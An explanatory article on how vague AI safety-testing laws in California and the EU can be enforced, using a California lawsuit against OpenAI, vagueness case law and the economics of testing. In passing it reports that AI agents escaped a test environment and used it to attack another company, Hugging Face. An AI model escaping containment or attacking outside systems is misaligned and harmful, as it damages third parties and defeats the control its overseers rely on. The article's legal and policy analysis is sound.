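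OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the investigation (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). No court has ruled on the claims.

The older laws have some advantages for the state. They apply regardless of how much computing power OpenAI used to train the internal model. They don't require a death or injury, whereas SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident usually does when a developer loses control of a model. They also cover ordinary public statements, such as blog posts about how safely a company tests.

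The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than half of a single maximum fine under SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

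The other remedies Bonta seeks may matter more. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit could produce a fuller account of what happened, because OpenAI would have to hand over evidence. Unless the two sides settle first, that evidence might reveal far more about the company's testing than a transparency report does.

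Other states are pursuing the same incident. In a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published in August, several attorneys general criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its "secure and isolated" test environment was actually secure or isolated. Alabama then issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

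Their complaint about the environment suggests that vague words are enforceable when the failure is obvious. "Secure" has no precise meaning, but nobody could call the environment secure after hundreds of agents had used it to attack another company. A developer that tests with too few prompts leaves no such evidence. The model may cause no harm for years, and if it does, the state would have to show that a larger test would have revealed the problem.

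OpenAI has asked for a more specific law. After the attack, it called for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. This is consistent with the incentive, because a specific duty in the statute would also bind OpenAI's competitors, unlike a specific promise in its own framework.

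### European enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's first known step was to send requests for information in August, which included questions about outside evaluations. It does not appear to have fined anyone yet, but four months is a short time for such a case.

The Commission's requests for information can make a vague duty more precise. The Commission can fine a developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which is often easier to prove than inadequate testing. If it asks how many independent prompts a test contained, and a developer that used slight variations of 40 questions answers 3,000, that answer may itself be an offence. A vague answer can also lead to a fine if it is incomplete.

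When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice. Signing the Code therefore gives a developer some protection, but also gives officials a detailed list of commitments to check.

### Can a testing law be too vague to enforce?

The US Constitution doesn't allow the government to punish people under a law so vague that they can't tell what it forbids. Courts ask whether the law gives fair notice to the people it covers and whether it limits officials enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Arbitrary enforcement would be a concern with an official test like the one in Hangzhou, which a company reportedly failed without a clear explanation.

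Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local law that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can be expected to read the relevant laws before they act, and can often ask officials what the rules mean. It also accepted more vagueness where the penalties are civil, and demanded more clarity where a law might interfere with free speech.

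A frontier developer would find it hard to get an entire testing law struck down for vagueness, because it has lawyers and technical experts and the penalties are mostly civil. A developer accused of breaking its own framework would have an even weaker argument, because it wrote the framework.

The closest parallel is a data security case. Hackers broke into the computers of Wyndham, a hotel company, three times in 2008 and 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company for "unfair" security practices. Wyndham objected that the FTC had never told it which measures to take. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2015. It held that Wyndham could have weighed the costs and benefits of better security, and should certainly have seen the problem after the second attack. A developer whose agents had already escaped from one test would have the same difficulty arguing that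 it hadn't been told what to do.

In 2018, by contrast, another appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a "reasonably designed" security programme, because the order didn't specify what the company had to do. The ruling doesn't bind California's courts, but OpenAI could make a similar argument if a judge ordered it to monitor its agents "adequately". An order for a person to review every serious alert within an hour would be much less open to that challenge. If a law leaves out such details, the order enforcing it may therefore have to include them.

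A regulator also can't apply a new interpretation to past conduct without warning. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside findings against two television networks because the broadcasting regulator had made its indecency policy stricter after the broadcasts. An AI regulator that had accepted tests with 500 prompts would have trouble fining a developer for such a test after deciding that the minimum was 3,000. It would first have to publish the new minimum.

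Disclosure duties may face a stricter legal test because they involve speech. In December 2025, xAI challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the company argues that the law destroys trade secrets and compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI also sued in April 2026 to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act. Neither law requires safety tests of frontier models, and no court appears to have ruled on whether a duty to run such tests is too vague. But a developer could make the same speech argument against a rule requiring it to publish its test methods.

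EU law has a similar principle, called legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and predictable enough for people to know their obligations. Courts apply it more strictly when a breach can cost money, but they still accept broad wording. In 2008 the chemicals company Evonik Degussa argued that the rule allowing cartel fines of up to 10% of turnover gave the Commission too much freedom. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed, partly because a company with good legal advice could predict the likely fine from the Commission's published practice and earlier judgments.

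"State of the art" would probably survive a similar challenge because the Code explains the term at length. A particular fine would be easier to challenge if the Commission had never indicated that the developer's sample was too small. EU courts also expect the Commission to follow its own published guidelines unless it gives good reasons not to. Developers therefore have good reason to want the AI Office's views on sample sizes published, and the AI Office has a reason to keep them private.

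### When vagueness helps

A precise rule can encourage developers to do only the minimum. If a law required 1,000 prompts, a developer that had run them all and then found a new way to bypass its model's refusals would have no legal reason to test it. If the law instead required adequate testing, the discovery would be evidence that the testing was incomplete.

Open-ended duties can also become stricter without new legislation. If leading developers start running every prompt several times, a developer that still runs each prompt only once may fall below the state of the art, even if officials accepted the same test a year earlier.

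Uncertainty can also make companies do more than the law requires. The economists Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in 1986 that this depends on how much a company can reduce its chance of a penalty by taking extra care. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion faces a maximum EU fine of $600 million, and thinks that adding 4,000 prompts would cut its chance of that fine from 2% to 1%. The extra prompts are then worth up to $6 million (1% of $600 million). If the maximum fine were $1 million, they would be worth only $10,000, which might not be enough to pay the specialists who write them.

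These figures assume the regulator examines every model. If it examined only one in 20, the extra prompts would be worth $300,000 under the EU maximum and $500 under the smaller fine. A vague duty with weak enforcement can therefore produce less testing than a modest fixed minimum, particularly from developers willing to risk a fine.

The argument for vagueness holds only if someone other than the developer decides what the words mean. If a developer promises "appropriate" testing in its own framework and courts accept its interpretation, the developer faces no uncertainty that would make it test more. Its obligations also don't rise when other developers improve their testing, unless it chooses to rewrite the promise.
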